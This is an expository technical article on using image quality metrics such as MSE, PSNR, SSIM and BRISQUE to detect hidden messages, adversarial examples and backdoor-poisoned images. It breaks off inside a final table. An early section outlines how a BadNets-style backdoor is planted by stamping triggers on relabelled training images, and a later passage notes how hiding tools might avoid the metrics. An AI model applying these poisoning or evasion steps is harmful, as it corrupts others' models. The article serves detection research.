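# Image quality metrics as features for detecting manipulated or backdoored images

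## What quality metrics measure and what the detectors look for

An image quality metric is a computed score that estimates how degraded a picture looks to a person. Engineers use such metrics to adjust video streams, tune compression software and compare one program with another. The best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM). Since the early 2000s, researchers have also used these metrics to find tampered pictures. The person checking usually has no original to compare the image with. Can a quality score still show that someone altered it?

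### The altered images

In image steganography, a sender conceals the existence of a message by embedding it in an ordinary picture (the cover image) to make a stego image. The simplest programs overwrite the last binary digit of each pixel value, so a grey level of 142 may become 143. In *Steganalysis Using Image Quality Metrics*, Avcıbaş, Memon and Sankur (2003) sought to distinguish stego images from cover images. They did not need to read the message, because a censor can block or scramble a file on suspicion alone.

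In a familiar kind of manipulated image, someone pastes a figure from another picture into a photograph, or copies a patch of grass over an unwanted object. The pasted part often differs from its surroundings in focus, noise and compression history.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it, while a person still sees the same picture. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, which NIST, the US standards institute, lists alongside poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

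Poisoning happens earlier, during the collection of training data, and can be used to plant a backdoor. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which dates back to the 2017 BadNets attack. The attacker chooses a pattern (the trigger), its position and a target class, then stamps the pattern on some training images from other classes, relabels them as the target class and returns them to the training set. A model trained on that set works normally on clean images but assigns any image with the trigger to the target class. Altering 1% of the training data can be enough.

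The BadNets trigger is a fixed patch. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists later types, including patterns that are blended into the image, scattered in pieces, or different for each image. Attackers can also use what *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) calls an image-scaling attack, which disguises a poisoned image so that its real content appears only when software shrinks it to the model's input size.

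### Mean squared error and PSNR

The simplest metric is the mean squared error, MSE. Take two images $x$ and $y$ with $N$ pixels each, subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Identical images have an MSE of 0. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

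$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $L$ is the range of possible pixel values, 255 for an 8-bit greyscale image. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference, and doubling the MSE lowers the PSNR by about 3 dB. If random message bits overwrite the least significant bit of every pixel, about half the pixels change, each by one grey level. The MSE is then about 0.5 and the PSNR about 51 dB.

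Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR contains no information that MSE lacks unless the images have different pixel ranges. They also explain that relying on MSE means assuming that every pixel counts equally, that shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way makes no difference, and that the sign of an error doesn't matter. In one demonstration, adding a constant to every pixel of a photograph brightens it evenly, while adding the same constant with random signs makes it grainy, but both versions have an MSE of 400.

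### Structural similarity

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, built SSIM on the premise that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene, so that a good metric should measure how much structure a distortion destroys. SSIM compares a small window of one image with the window at the same position in the other. It makes three comparisons, of brightness, contrast and pattern:

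$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1},\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2},\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the mean pixel values in the two windows, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. Apart from its constant, $s$ is the correlation coefficient. It is high when light and dark pixels fall in the same places, regardless of overall brightness and contrast.

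The constants keep the fractions stable when a denominator comes close to zero, as it does for contrast in a patch of clear sky. Wang and Bovik's earlier index had no such constants and gave erratic results in flat regions. The 2004 version sets $C_1=(0.01L)^2$, $C_2=(0.03L)^2$ and $C_3=C_2/2$, which for 8-bit images come to about 6.5, 58.5 and 29.3. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that changing them made little difference. With this choice of $C_3$, the product of the three terms simplifies to

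$$\mathrm{SSIM}=l\cdot c\cdot s=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The result equals 1 only when the windows are identical. It can fall below zero, because two patterns can be negatively correlated.

A window of four equally weighted pixels is enough to work through by hand. Let the original values be 100, 110, 120 and 130, and suppose someone brightens the last pixel by 20, which gives 100, 110, 120 and 150. The means are 115 and 120. The variances, dividing by $N-1=3$, are 166.7 and 466.7, so the standard deviations are 12.91 and 21.60, and the covariance is 266.7. Then

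$$l=\frac{2(115)(120)+6.5}{115^2+120^2+6.5}=0.999$$

$$c=\frac{2(12.91)(21.60)+58.5}{166.7+466.7+58.5}=0.891$$

$$s=\frac{266.7+29.3}{(12.91)(21.60)+29.3}=0.960$$

and the product is 0.855. The MSE of the window is $20^2/4=100$. Now suppose that the editor had instead added 10 to all four pixels. The MSE is again 100, but contrast and pattern are exactly as before, so $c$ and $s$ are both 1 and the SSIM is 0.997.

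To score a whole image, Wang and colleagues slide an 11×11 window across it, give more weight to the pixels near the window's centre, and average the scores of all the windows. This average is usually reported as the image's SSIM. The individual window scores form a map of where the image is damaged. Averaging them loses that map and removes most of the effect of a change that touches only a few windows.

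Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on a standard test photograph called "Boat", which they distorted in five ways, each to an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.99 after a brightness shift, 0.92 after a contrast stretch, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after JPEG compression. In another test, they held the MSE at 2,500 and altered the pixels to make SSIM as high or as low as possible. Starting from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, they reached a maximum of 0.93 and a minimum of −0.54. Some structures in the lowest-scoring image had reversed contrast.

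SSIM changes little when an image's overall brightness shifts slightly. This helps a detector ignore harmless exposure adjustments, but it also makes SSIM a poor feature for detecting a trigger that slightly brightens the whole image.

SSIM values from different papers are not always comparable. Yin and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.773 for WaNet, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.978 for the same attack and dataset. The two papers' PSNR values are much closer, at 30.0 and 31.5 dB. The attack settings may have differed, but part of the gap in SSIM may also come from how each group calculated SSIM. Kim and colleagues mention that the formula can be applied to blocks or to the whole image.

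### Metrics with and without an original

MSE, PSNR and SSIM are full-reference metrics, which compare an image with a second one, normally the undistorted original. Reduced-reference metrics use only a few stored measurements of the original. No-reference metrics score an image alone, which is harder. General-purpose no-reference methods do reasonably well on blur, noise and JPEG blocks, according to *No-reference Quality Assessment of Contrast-distorted Images using Contrast-enhanced Pseudo Reference* (2025), but researchers have had to develop special ones for images with distorted contrast.

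Papers on backdoors often report full-reference scores, which are easy to misread. These scores compare a triggered image with its clean original, and a researcher studying an attack has both. Tajalli and colleagues made this comparison for ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch gave a PSNR of 25.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.956. Grond, which changes many pixels slightly, gave 30.7 dB and 0.934, so its images are closer to the originals than BadNets images by PSNR but further from them by SSIM.

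An attack's training images and trigger images can have different scores. With Adap-Patch, the poisoned training images scored 28.7 dB and the images that later triggered the backdoor scored 18.2 dB.

A defender doesn't have the clean version of a suspect image, so they can't compute any of these numbers. Detectors therefore either make a comparison image from the suspect one, for example by blurring or rescaling it, or use no-reference metrics.

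### From judging quality to detecting changes

Researchers judge a quality metric by how well its scores match people's ratings. Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photographs to various degrees, which gave them 344 images. Viewers rated each one on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". SSIM predicted the average ratings better than PSNR and two other models on every measure of agreement they used.

A detection feature, by contrast, should take different values for altered and clean images, whether or not anyone can see a difference. The image with a message hidden in the last digits of its pixel values scores 51 dB. That score correctly indicates nearly perfect quality, but it is useless for detection unless the tiny drop in quality stands out from the ordinary variation between pictures. Conversely, a badly focused photo gets a poor quality score even though nobody has tampered with it.

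Avcıbaş and colleagues made this change of purpose explicit. They reasoned that embedding a message always degrades an image, however slightly, and that the degradation can serve as a signature. They then redefined the usual requirements for a quality metric to suit detection. Accuracy meant detecting a message with the fewest errors on average. Monotonicity meant that the score should move steadily in one direction as the message grows longer. Consistency meant that the metric should work across many embedding methods and kinds of picture, so that differences between pictures do not obscure the differences a message makes.

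Consistency is the hardest property to achieve because a brick wall and a clear sky differ in almost every statistic by far more than either differs from a copy of itself containing a hidden message. To find which metrics were consistent despite this, Avcıbaş and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether scores differ more between groups (here marked and unmarked images) than the scatter within each group would explain. The family of metrics that includes MSE passed this test for digital watermarks, which must survive compression and filtering, but failed it for programs that hide ordinary messages. A metric can therefore help detect one manipulation but not another, and how well it predicts human ratings does not determine which manipulations it can detect.

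A manipulation can be detectable even when the image has a good quality score. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet and BppAttack, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels, changed the images very little but still left measurable traces in the models trained on them. A metric computed from the image cannot detect those traces, so a defender needs access to the model to use them.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

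A detector converts each image into a score, and by convention a higher score means a more suspicious image. The score may be as simple as the MSE between the image and a processed copy of it. With SSIM the low values are the suspicious ones, so the designer reverses the direction. The detector flags every image whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose that someone tests such a detector on 100 manipulated and 900 clean images, with these results:

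| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manipulated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 manipulated images and 45 of 900 clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of manipulated images it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags, is 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all images it classifies correctly, is (80 + 855)/1,000, or 93.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were manipulated, is 80/125, or 64%.

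The names for these error rates vary between fields. Kim and colleagues use "false rejection rate" for the false positive rate and "false acceptance rate" for the share of manipulated images that the detector misses, which would be 20% here.

All these figures are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more manipulated images but also flags more clean ones. To evaluate the score independently of any one threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

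For example, if three manipulated images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine ways to pair a manipulated image with a clean one. The manipulated image scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 usually means that the designer has the direction of the score backwards.

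## Choosing a comparison image when the original is missing

Avcıbaş and colleagues made their comparison image by blurring the suspect one. They measured the distance between the two with several metrics, then trained a classifier to use those distances to distinguish marked images from clean ones.

*Image Quality Statistics and their use in Steganalysis and Compression* (Avcibas, 2001), the doctoral thesis behind the method, calls the blurred copy a common reference. Every image is blurred in the same way, so the distance between one image and its blurred copy can be compared with the distance for another. The copy doesn't have to be a good reconstruction of the original.

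### What the blurred copy leaves over

Call the clean image $f$ and whatever someone embedded in it $w$, so that the marked image is $g=f+w$. Let $H$ stand for blurring. Blurring a sum of two images gives the same result as blurring each and adding them, so

$$g-Hg=(f-Hf)+(w-Hw)$$

The first bracket holds the picture's own fine detail, such as edges, grain and texture, which is also present for a clean image. The second bracket is an estimate of the embedded signal, and it is zero for a clean image. The detector has to pick up the embedded signal on top of the fine detail.

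When a blurred copy serves as the comparison image, edges can leave much larger differences than a hidden message does. For example, a row of pixels might have the values 100, 100, 100, 100, 140, 140 and 140, continuing unchanged at both ends. The blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The last dark pixel becomes 110 and the first bright one 130, so subtracting the blurred row from the unblurred one leaves −10 and +10 at the edge and zero elsewhere. If a message raises the second pixel to 101, the subtraction also leaves +0.5 at that pixel and −0.25 on each side of it. The +0.5 is only half the real change, because the other half is in the blurred copy, and the differences at the edge are twenty times larger.

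Using a local average has a statistical justification. If the pixel values in a neighbourhood follow a Gaussian distribution, their mean is the maximum likelihood estimate of the unmarked pixel, meaning the value that makes the observed pixels most probable. Subtracting this estimate from the observed pixel gives an estimate of the mark. If the values follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the maximum likelihood estimate is the median. Avcıbaş and colleagues tried both and got slightly better detection with the mean. They chose a Gaussian blur with a 3×3 mask, which gives nearer pixels more weight, and set the blur's width by experiment.

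A hidden message adds little to the MSE between an image and its blurred copy. A 3×3 blur with weights of 4/16 at the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 at the corners leaves about 64% of a random message's energy in the difference image. A message that fills the least significant bit of every pixel has an MSE of 0.5, so it raises the MSE from the blurred copy by about 0.32. If that MSE is 4 for a smooth portrait and 100 for a photograph of gravel, the message raises the values to 4.32 and 100.32. Any MSE threshold low enough to catch the marked portrait would also flag the clean gravel.

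### Selecting metrics by analysis of variance

Different metrics react to different kinds of damage, so Avcıbaş and colleagues started from a broad pool. Avcıbaş, Sankur and Sayood had already compared 26 metrics in *Statistical evaluation of image quality measures* (2002), using 30 images (ten satellite pictures, ten faces and ten textures). They compressed the images, blurred them and added noise, then calculated how strongly each metric responded to the damage and to the class of picture.

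They expressed the response as an F ratio. For a metric $m$ measured on $k$ groups of $n$ images each, the basic form is

$$F=\frac{n\sum_{j}(\bar m_j-\bar m)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{i}(m_{ij}-\bar m_j)^2/\big(k(n-1)\big)}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ in group $j$, $\bar m_j$ is the group's average and $\bar m$ is the average over everything. The numerator measures the spread between groups and the denominator the scatter within them.

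MSE had an F ratio of 9,880 for added noise but only 44 for blur. A metric based on spectral phase, the position of the light and dark bands at each spatial frequency, had F ratios of 47 for noise and 1,128 for blur. Normalized cross-correlation had an F ratio of 1.35 for the amount of JPEG compression and 124.6 for the class of picture, so in that test it varied mostly with the picture's content.

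For the 2003 detector, Avcıbaş and colleagues put 19 candidate metrics through a similar test. *Optimized Image Steganalysis through Feature Selection using MBEGA* (2010) lists them, from the largest single pixel difference to errors weighted by a model of human vision. Each metric measured the distance between an image and its own blurred copy. The watermark test had one group of clean images and three groups of marked images, each from a different watermarking program. The test for hidden messages had the same layout with three message-hiding programs, and a pooled test had seven groups. The team looked for metrics with an F ratio so large that it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if marking had no effect.

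A faint mark is hard to detect with this test. Suppose that three clean images have MSEs of 4, 50 and 96 from their blurred copies, and that embedding a message adds 0.3 to each MSE. The metric rises for every image, but F is only about 0.00006 because the analysis does not pair each marked image with its clean original. The test is still right for this purpose, since the detector will not have the clean original either.

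Ten metrics passed at least one of the tests and went into the detector:

| Metric | What it compares | Watermarks | Hidden messages | Pooled |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the pixel differences | yes | | yes |
| Mean square error | Average squared pixel difference | yes | | yes |
| Czekanowski measure | Overlap between the colour values at each pixel | yes | | yes |
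| Image fidelity | Squared error relative to the image's total energy | yes | | |
| Normalized cross-correlation | Product of the two images, relative to the first one's energy | yes | | |
| Angle mean | Angle between the colours at each pixel | | yes | yes |
| Spectral magnitude distance | Strength of each spatial frequency | yes | | yes |
| Median block spectral phase | Position of each frequency's bands, in blocks of 32×32 pixels | | yes | yes |
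| Median block weighted spectral distance | Strength and position together, in the same blocks | | yes | yes |
| Normalized HVS error | Squared error after a filter that imitates human vision | yes | yes | yes |

Only the human-vision error appears in all three sets. The watermark set relies on total pixel differences and correlation, while the hidden-message set contains neither, probably because watermarks have to survive processing and are therefore stronger signals. Hidden-message software can change pixels by just one grey level, and such changes easily disappear in a total, as the gravel example shows.

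The angle between colours can reveal a change that is hard to detect in the MSE. A pixel's red, green and blue values form a vector in three dimensions. Moving from (100, 100, 100) to (110, 110, 110), as at a soft grey edge, lengthens the vector without turning it, while moving from (100, 100, 100) to (101, 100, 99) turns it by about half a degree. When an image's fine detail is mostly changes in brightness, independent changes to the three colours therefore stand out more clearly in the angle than in the MSE. The angle is useless for greyscale images because all their colour vectors point the same way.

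The two block metrics each take the median over all the blocks, so a change confined to a few blocks hardly affects the result. This did little harm when the mark was spread over the picture, but it would be a serious weakness against a small patch.

### Turning the distances into a decision

The classifier is a weighted sum. Avcıbaş and colleagues normalized the metric scores $m_1,\dots,m_q$ of each training image and labelled the image −1 if it was clean and 1 if it was marked. They then fitted

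$$\hat y=\beta_1m_1+\beta_2m_2+\dots+\beta_qm_q$$

by choosing the weights that brought $\hat y$ as close as possible to the labels in squared error. With one row of scores per training image in a matrix $M$ and the labels in a vector $y$, the solution is $\hat\beta=(M^{\mathsf T}M)^{-1}M^{\mathsf T}y$. To test a new image, the program blurs it, computes the same metrics and applies the weights. A result above zero means "marked".

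A weighted sum of metrics can separate marked from clean images even when no single metric can. Suppose two metrics both score 4 for the clean portrait and 100 for the clean gravel, and a message adds 0.3 to the first metric and nothing to the second. Neither metric works alone, but their difference is 0 for both clean pictures and 0.3 for both marked ones, so regression would give one metric a positive weight and the other a negative weight. Real metrics never cancel exactly, and the method's success depends on how close they come.

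The threshold of zero is the midpoint between the two labels and doesn't fix the false positive rate at a chosen level. Someone screening thousands of mostly clean pictures would probably want a higher threshold.

### The eight experiments

The team chose three watermarking methods. Digimarc was a commercial Photoshop plug-in, PGS came from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, and Cox and colleagues' method altered the 1,000 most significant frequency coefficients of an image. The team ran Digimarc and PGS at four strengths each. The three message-hiding programs were Steganos and S-Tools, which work on pixel values, and Jsteg, which works on the frequency coefficients of JPEG files.

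The hidden messages were 1/10 or 1/40 of the cover image's size for Steganos and S-Tools, and 1/100 for Jsteg. In an uncompressed image with eight bits per value, a 1/10 message would fill 80% of the least significant bits and a 1/40 message would fill 20%, so some of the test messages were large. The images included computer graphics, dark and bright scenes, fine textures and standard test photographs such as "Lena".

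| Experiment | Marks in the training images | Marks in the test images | Metrics |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Each watermarking method separately | The same method | 7 |
| 2 | All three watermarking methods | The same three | 7 |
| 3 | Digimarc | PGS and Cox | 7 |
| 4 | Each message-hiding program separately | The same program | 4 |
| 5 | All three message-hiding programs | The same three | 4 |
| 6 | Steganos and S-Tools | Jsteg | 4 |
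| 7 | All six | The same six | 8 |
| 8 | Steganos, S-Tools and Digimarc | Jsteg and Cox | 8 |

Experiments 3, 6 and 8 were the hardest and most informative, because a real inspector rarely knows which embedding program a sender used. Avcıbaş and colleagues report that the classifier could still separate marked from clean images when it had not been trained on images from that program. They took this as evidence that the metrics capture something common to many embedding methods.

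In *A review on blind detection for image steganography*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2008) credit the group with the first blind detector, in 2000, but call this way of training "half-blind" because the classifier still learns from images that known programs have marked. A fully blind detector learns only from clean images and flags any image that looks different from them.

Avcıbaş and colleagues conceded that their classification scores might "leave something to be desired". They defended the scores as a trade-off for generality and expected a detector built for fewer programs to do better. In their 2002 comparison, Avcıbaş and colleagues reported that an earlier version of the detector had found watermarks with 85% accuracy, and they planned to extend their detection experiments to more embedding tools.

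The samples were small. The 2003 paper lists its training and test images individually by number. Luo and colleagues give a total of 48 images, 12 clean and 36 watermarked, for an earlier experiment on telling the three watermarking methods apart. With 12 clean images, a single false alarm changes the false positive rate by more than eight percentage points, and a detector that flagged everything would be right on 75% of the set. Experiments of this size can show that the metrics carry a signal, but not that the error rate is low enough for screening large collections.

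Avcıbaş and colleagues also suggest that designers of hiding programs try not to disturb the metrics that passed their tests. Keeping the MSE low isn't enough, because a spectral metric may still reveal the message. Their experiments used existing programs, none designed to evade this detector.

### Other filters and other comparison images

An ideal filter would remove the whole mark and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so the difference image would contain only the mark. With real filters, a stronger blur leaves more of the mark in the difference image, but also more of the picture's detail.

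Avcıbaş and colleagues found that a Wiener filter worked better than Gaussian blurring for Digimarc and that denoising worked better for Jsteg. They kept the Gaussian filter because it worked well for all the programs. That was a sensible choice for detection when the program is unknown, but someone who suspects a particular program could do better with another filter.

The common local form of the Wiener filter shows what such a choice involves. It smooths each pixel according to how varied its surroundings are. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance in a small neighbourhood, and $\nu^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise, then wherever $\sigma^2$ exceeds $\nu^2$ the filtered pixel and the remainder are

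$$\hat f=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2-\nu^2}{\sigma^2}(g-\mu),\qquad g-\hat f=\frac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2}(g-\mu)$$

If $\nu^2$ is 0.5, the difference image keeps half of each pixel's deviation from the local mean in a patch of sky with a variance of 1, but only 0.25% in grass with a variance of 200. This prevents the grass from dominating the difference image, but it also suppresses any message hidden there.

If a file is known to be a JPEG, a different kind of comparison is possible. *Optimized Image Steganalysis through Feature Selection using MBEGA* describes a method by Fridrich and colleagues that shifts the image by four pixels in each direction and crops it to make a "virtual clean" JPEG. JPEG works in blocks of 8×8 pixels, so the new block boundaries run through the middle of the old blocks. This barely changes the picture's content but breaks up the pattern that embedding left in the old blocks.

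The idea also works for audio. In *Steganalysis of audio based on audio quality metrics*, Ozer, Avcibas and colleagues (2003) compared sound recordings with denoised versions of themselves and used the distances between them to detect hidden messages. Researchers later applied the comparison with a blurred copy to edited photographs. Kim and colleagues detect image-scaling attacks by comparing an image with a copy they have shrunk and enlarged again. Some detectors of small changes repair only selected pixels, so the other pixels are identical in both images and add nothing to the measured difference.

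### How later detectors compare

Most later work on hidden messages dropped the comparison image. By 2008, quality metrics were only one of the six families into which Luo and colleagues sorted the features in use. In *Steganalysis Using Higher-Order Image Statistics*, Lyu and Farid (2006) used statistics of wavelets, which split a picture into detail at several scales and orientations. In *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) modelled the differences between neighbouring pixels and tested their detector on four image databases. Subtracting neighbouring pixels suppresses the picture's content much as subtracting a blurred copy does, but these features describe the pattern of what remains instead of reducing it to an overall distance.

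The tests also grew larger. *Universal Stego Post-processing for Enhancing Image Steganography* (2019) used 10,000 greyscale photographs, half for training and half for testing. Detection accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 79.7% for four methods that hide messages in pixel values, at 0.4 message bits per pixel. It ranged from 87.1% to 89.7% for three JPEG methods, at 0.4 bits per nonzero coefficient and a JPEG quality of 75.

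These figures aren't directly comparable with the early watermark detector's 85%. Newer hiding methods concentrate their changes in textured areas, where the picture's detail makes them harder to detect, so a detector that scores 75% against these methods may be far stronger than one that scored 85% against the programs of 2001.

Kharrazi, Sencar and Memon (2006) ran a larger test in *Performance study of common image steganography and steganalysis techniques* and found that traces of JPEG recompression confuse almost all the detectors they compared. Comparing an image with a blurred copy of itself doesn't avoid this problem, because recompression also changes the distance between the two. The clean images in an experiment therefore need the same compression history as the marked ones, or the classifier may learn to recognize compression.

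Watermarks cause a similar problem. In *Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images*, Le, Graf and Franz (2013) found that a hidden-message detector classified most images with one type of watermark as containing messages. They proposed a two-step classifier, which restored the original performance. The pooled experiments of 2003 counted both watermarks and hidden messages as positives, so for someone looking only for hidden messages, every watermark caught by a detector built this way would be a false alarm.

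Recent work on hidden messages also uses quality metrics for their older purpose of measuring visible damage. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a benchmark of hiding methods and detectors, measures how well a method conceals its payload by comparing cover and stego images with mean absolute error, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which uses the internal features of a neural network. When the payload is an image, the benchmark uses the same metrics to compare the secret image with the recovered version. It treats detection as a separate task, classifying images as cover or stego.

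## Choosing features that need no comparison image

A detector can work without a comparison image if clean photographs share enough regularities, because it can measure how far a suspect image departs from them. Vision researchers call these regularities natural scene statistics. "Natural" here means taken by a camera and not processed on a computer, so a photograph of an office qualifies as well as one of a forest. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) used the regularities to build a quality metric called BRISQUE, whose features were later used in detectors of adversarial examples.

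### Removing local brightness and contrast

The raw pixel values of a clear sky and a gravel path are very different. Mittal and colleagues therefore normalize every pixel $I(i,j)$ against its surroundings, by subtracting the local mean $\mu$ and dividing by the local standard deviation $\sigma$ plus one:

$$\hat I(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+1}$$

Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a 7×7 neighbourhood in which nearer pixels carry more weight. Like the constants in SSIM, the added 1 keeps the denominator away from zero.

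A pixel with value 124 in a smooth part of a portrait, where $\mu$ is 120 and $\sigma$ is 4, has a normalized value of 4/5, or 0.8. A pixel with value 160 in gravel, where $\mu$ is 120 and $\sigma$ is 39, has a normalized value of 40/40, or 1. Normalization reduces the tenfold difference between the raw deviations to a factor of 1.25.

If an alteration brightens each of these pixels by one grey level and barely changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the normalized value rises by 0.2 in the portrait but by only 0.025 in the gravel. Features built on these values therefore make changes confined to heavy texture harder to detect than changes in smooth areas.

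Normalization also removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels. Mittal and colleagues relied on Ruderman's earlier observation that the normalized values of natural images closely follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

### Fitting a curve to the values

Distortions change the histogram of normalized values in different ways. Blur gives it a sharper peak and heavier tails, while white noise thins the tails. To describe such changes with a few numbers, Mittal and colleagues fit a generalized Gaussian distribution:

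$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta\,\Gamma(1/\alpha)}\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad \beta=\sigma_f\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(1/\alpha)}{\Gamma(3/\alpha)}}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the fitted curve, $\alpha$ sets its shape and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. An $\alpha$ of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the Laplacian distribution.

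The program finds $\alpha$ by matching moments. It averages the absolute values and the squares of the normalized pixels, then looks for the $\alpha$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(\text{mean of }|x|)^2}{\text{mean of }x^2}=\frac{\Gamma(2/\alpha)^2}{\Gamma(1/\alpha)\,\Gamma(3/\alpha)}$$

The ratio is 0.637 for a bell curve and 0.5 for a Laplacian. If an image's normalized values have a mean absolute size of 0.70 and a mean square of 0.90, the ratio is 0.544, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.2. The image's first two features are its shape, 1.2, and its variance, 0.90.

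Shuffling the normalized values around the image would leave both features unchanged, so they cannot describe how light and dark pixels are arranged. To capture this arrangement, Mittal and colleagues multiply each normalized value by that of a neighbour. The product is positive if both pixels are lighter than their surroundings or both are darker, and negative if one is lighter and the other darker. One sign can be more common than the other, which makes the histogram of products lopsided, so they fit a curve with a separate spread on each side. The curve's shape, mean, left variance and right variance become four features.

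Mittal and colleagues do this in four directions: horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals. That makes 2 + 4×4 = 18 features. They compute the same 18 on a half-size copy of the image, for a total of 36.

### From features to a quality score

BRISQUE converts the 36 features into a score with a support vector regressor, a program that learns to predict a number from examples. The examples came from a collection of 29 photographs and 779 distorted copies, which viewers had rated. The distortions were JPEG and JPEG2000 compression, white noise, blur and simulated transmission errors. A lower BRISQUE score means better quality.

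Mittal and colleagues randomly split the collection into training and test images 1,000 times, always keeping all versions of a photograph in the same set. The median rank correlation between BRISQUE's predictions and the viewers' ratings was 0.94. SSIM reached 0.91 and PSNR 0.86, even though both use the original images for comparison. The products of neighbours reached 0.93 on their own, compared with 0.83 for the two histogram features.

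As with the older metrics, close agreement with human ratings doesn't make BRISQUE's score a good detection feature. Its regressor was trained on five common distortions, and that training didn't reward sensitivity to faint adversarial patterns.

The single score also doesn't show which features changed. Slight blur and slight noise might get the same score while moving the shape parameter in opposite directions. Mittal and colleagues also trained a classifier on the 36 features to identify which of five distortions an image had, and it was right 88.6% of the time. It identified white noise every time and JPEG2000 compression 82.9% of the time. A classifier trained on all the features can use these differences, but it needs labelled examples of manipulated images, while a single score needs only a threshold.

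NIQE, a related metric, needs neither human ratings nor manipulated examples. As *VCR* (2026), a paper on brightening dark photographs, describes it, NIQE first computes features of this kind for many undistorted photographs and records their average $m$ and covariance $S$. The score of a new image with features $f$ is its distance from that average:

$$\mathrm{NIQE}=\sqrt{(f-m)^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}(f-m)}$$

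With only one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the shape parameter averaged 2.0 in clean photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an image with a shape of 1.6 would score 2. Used as a detector, NIQE would be fully blind in Luo and colleagues' sense, because it learns only from clean images. It would also flag every kind of unusual image without distinguishing between them.

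### The first detectors of adversarial examples

In an early study, *Using image quality metrics to identify adversarial imagery for deep learning networks*, Harguess, Miclat and Raheema (2017) computed no-reference metrics on several databases of adversarial images and compared the results with those for popular image classification databases. They also looked for ordinary images whose quality was so poor that they could mislead a network.

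Akhtar, Monteiro and Falk (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Using No-Reference Image Quality Features*, combined ten quality features and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. They reported "promising results" against several attack methods and various kinds of added noise.

The figures in *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment* (Feng and Cai, 2020) clearly show the weakness of a single score. Feng and Cai used a neural network to predict how people would rate an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged images with a predicted rating below 0.3. They wanted to protect ResNet-152, a classifier trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet.

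Their main test used 37,962 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-152 classified correctly. They altered each one with a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern designed to mislead the model on almost any image. They also made 759,240 copies with ordinary blur, noise or compression, and gathered 8,000 "fooling images", abstract patterns that a classifier confidently labels as objects.

The universal perturbation lowered the median predicted rating only from 0.429 to 0.357, so the ratings of clean and perturbed images overlapped heavily. The threshold of 0.3 caught 4.21% of the perturbed photographs and wrongly flagged 2.44% of ImageNet's clean validation images. Raising the threshold to 0.35 caught 47.25% of the perturbed photographs. Raising it further to about 0.43, near the clean median, would have flagged about half of all clean images.

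Feng and Cai then added ResNet-152's own output. Its median confidence in its first choice was 0.929 for clean images and 0.452 for perturbed ones. They trained a classifier on six features, the predicted rating and the model's five highest class probabilities, using half of the perturbed photographs and their clean originals. They repeated this with ten random splits. The detection rates rose in every group:

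| Images | Rating below 0.3 | Rating and class probabilities |
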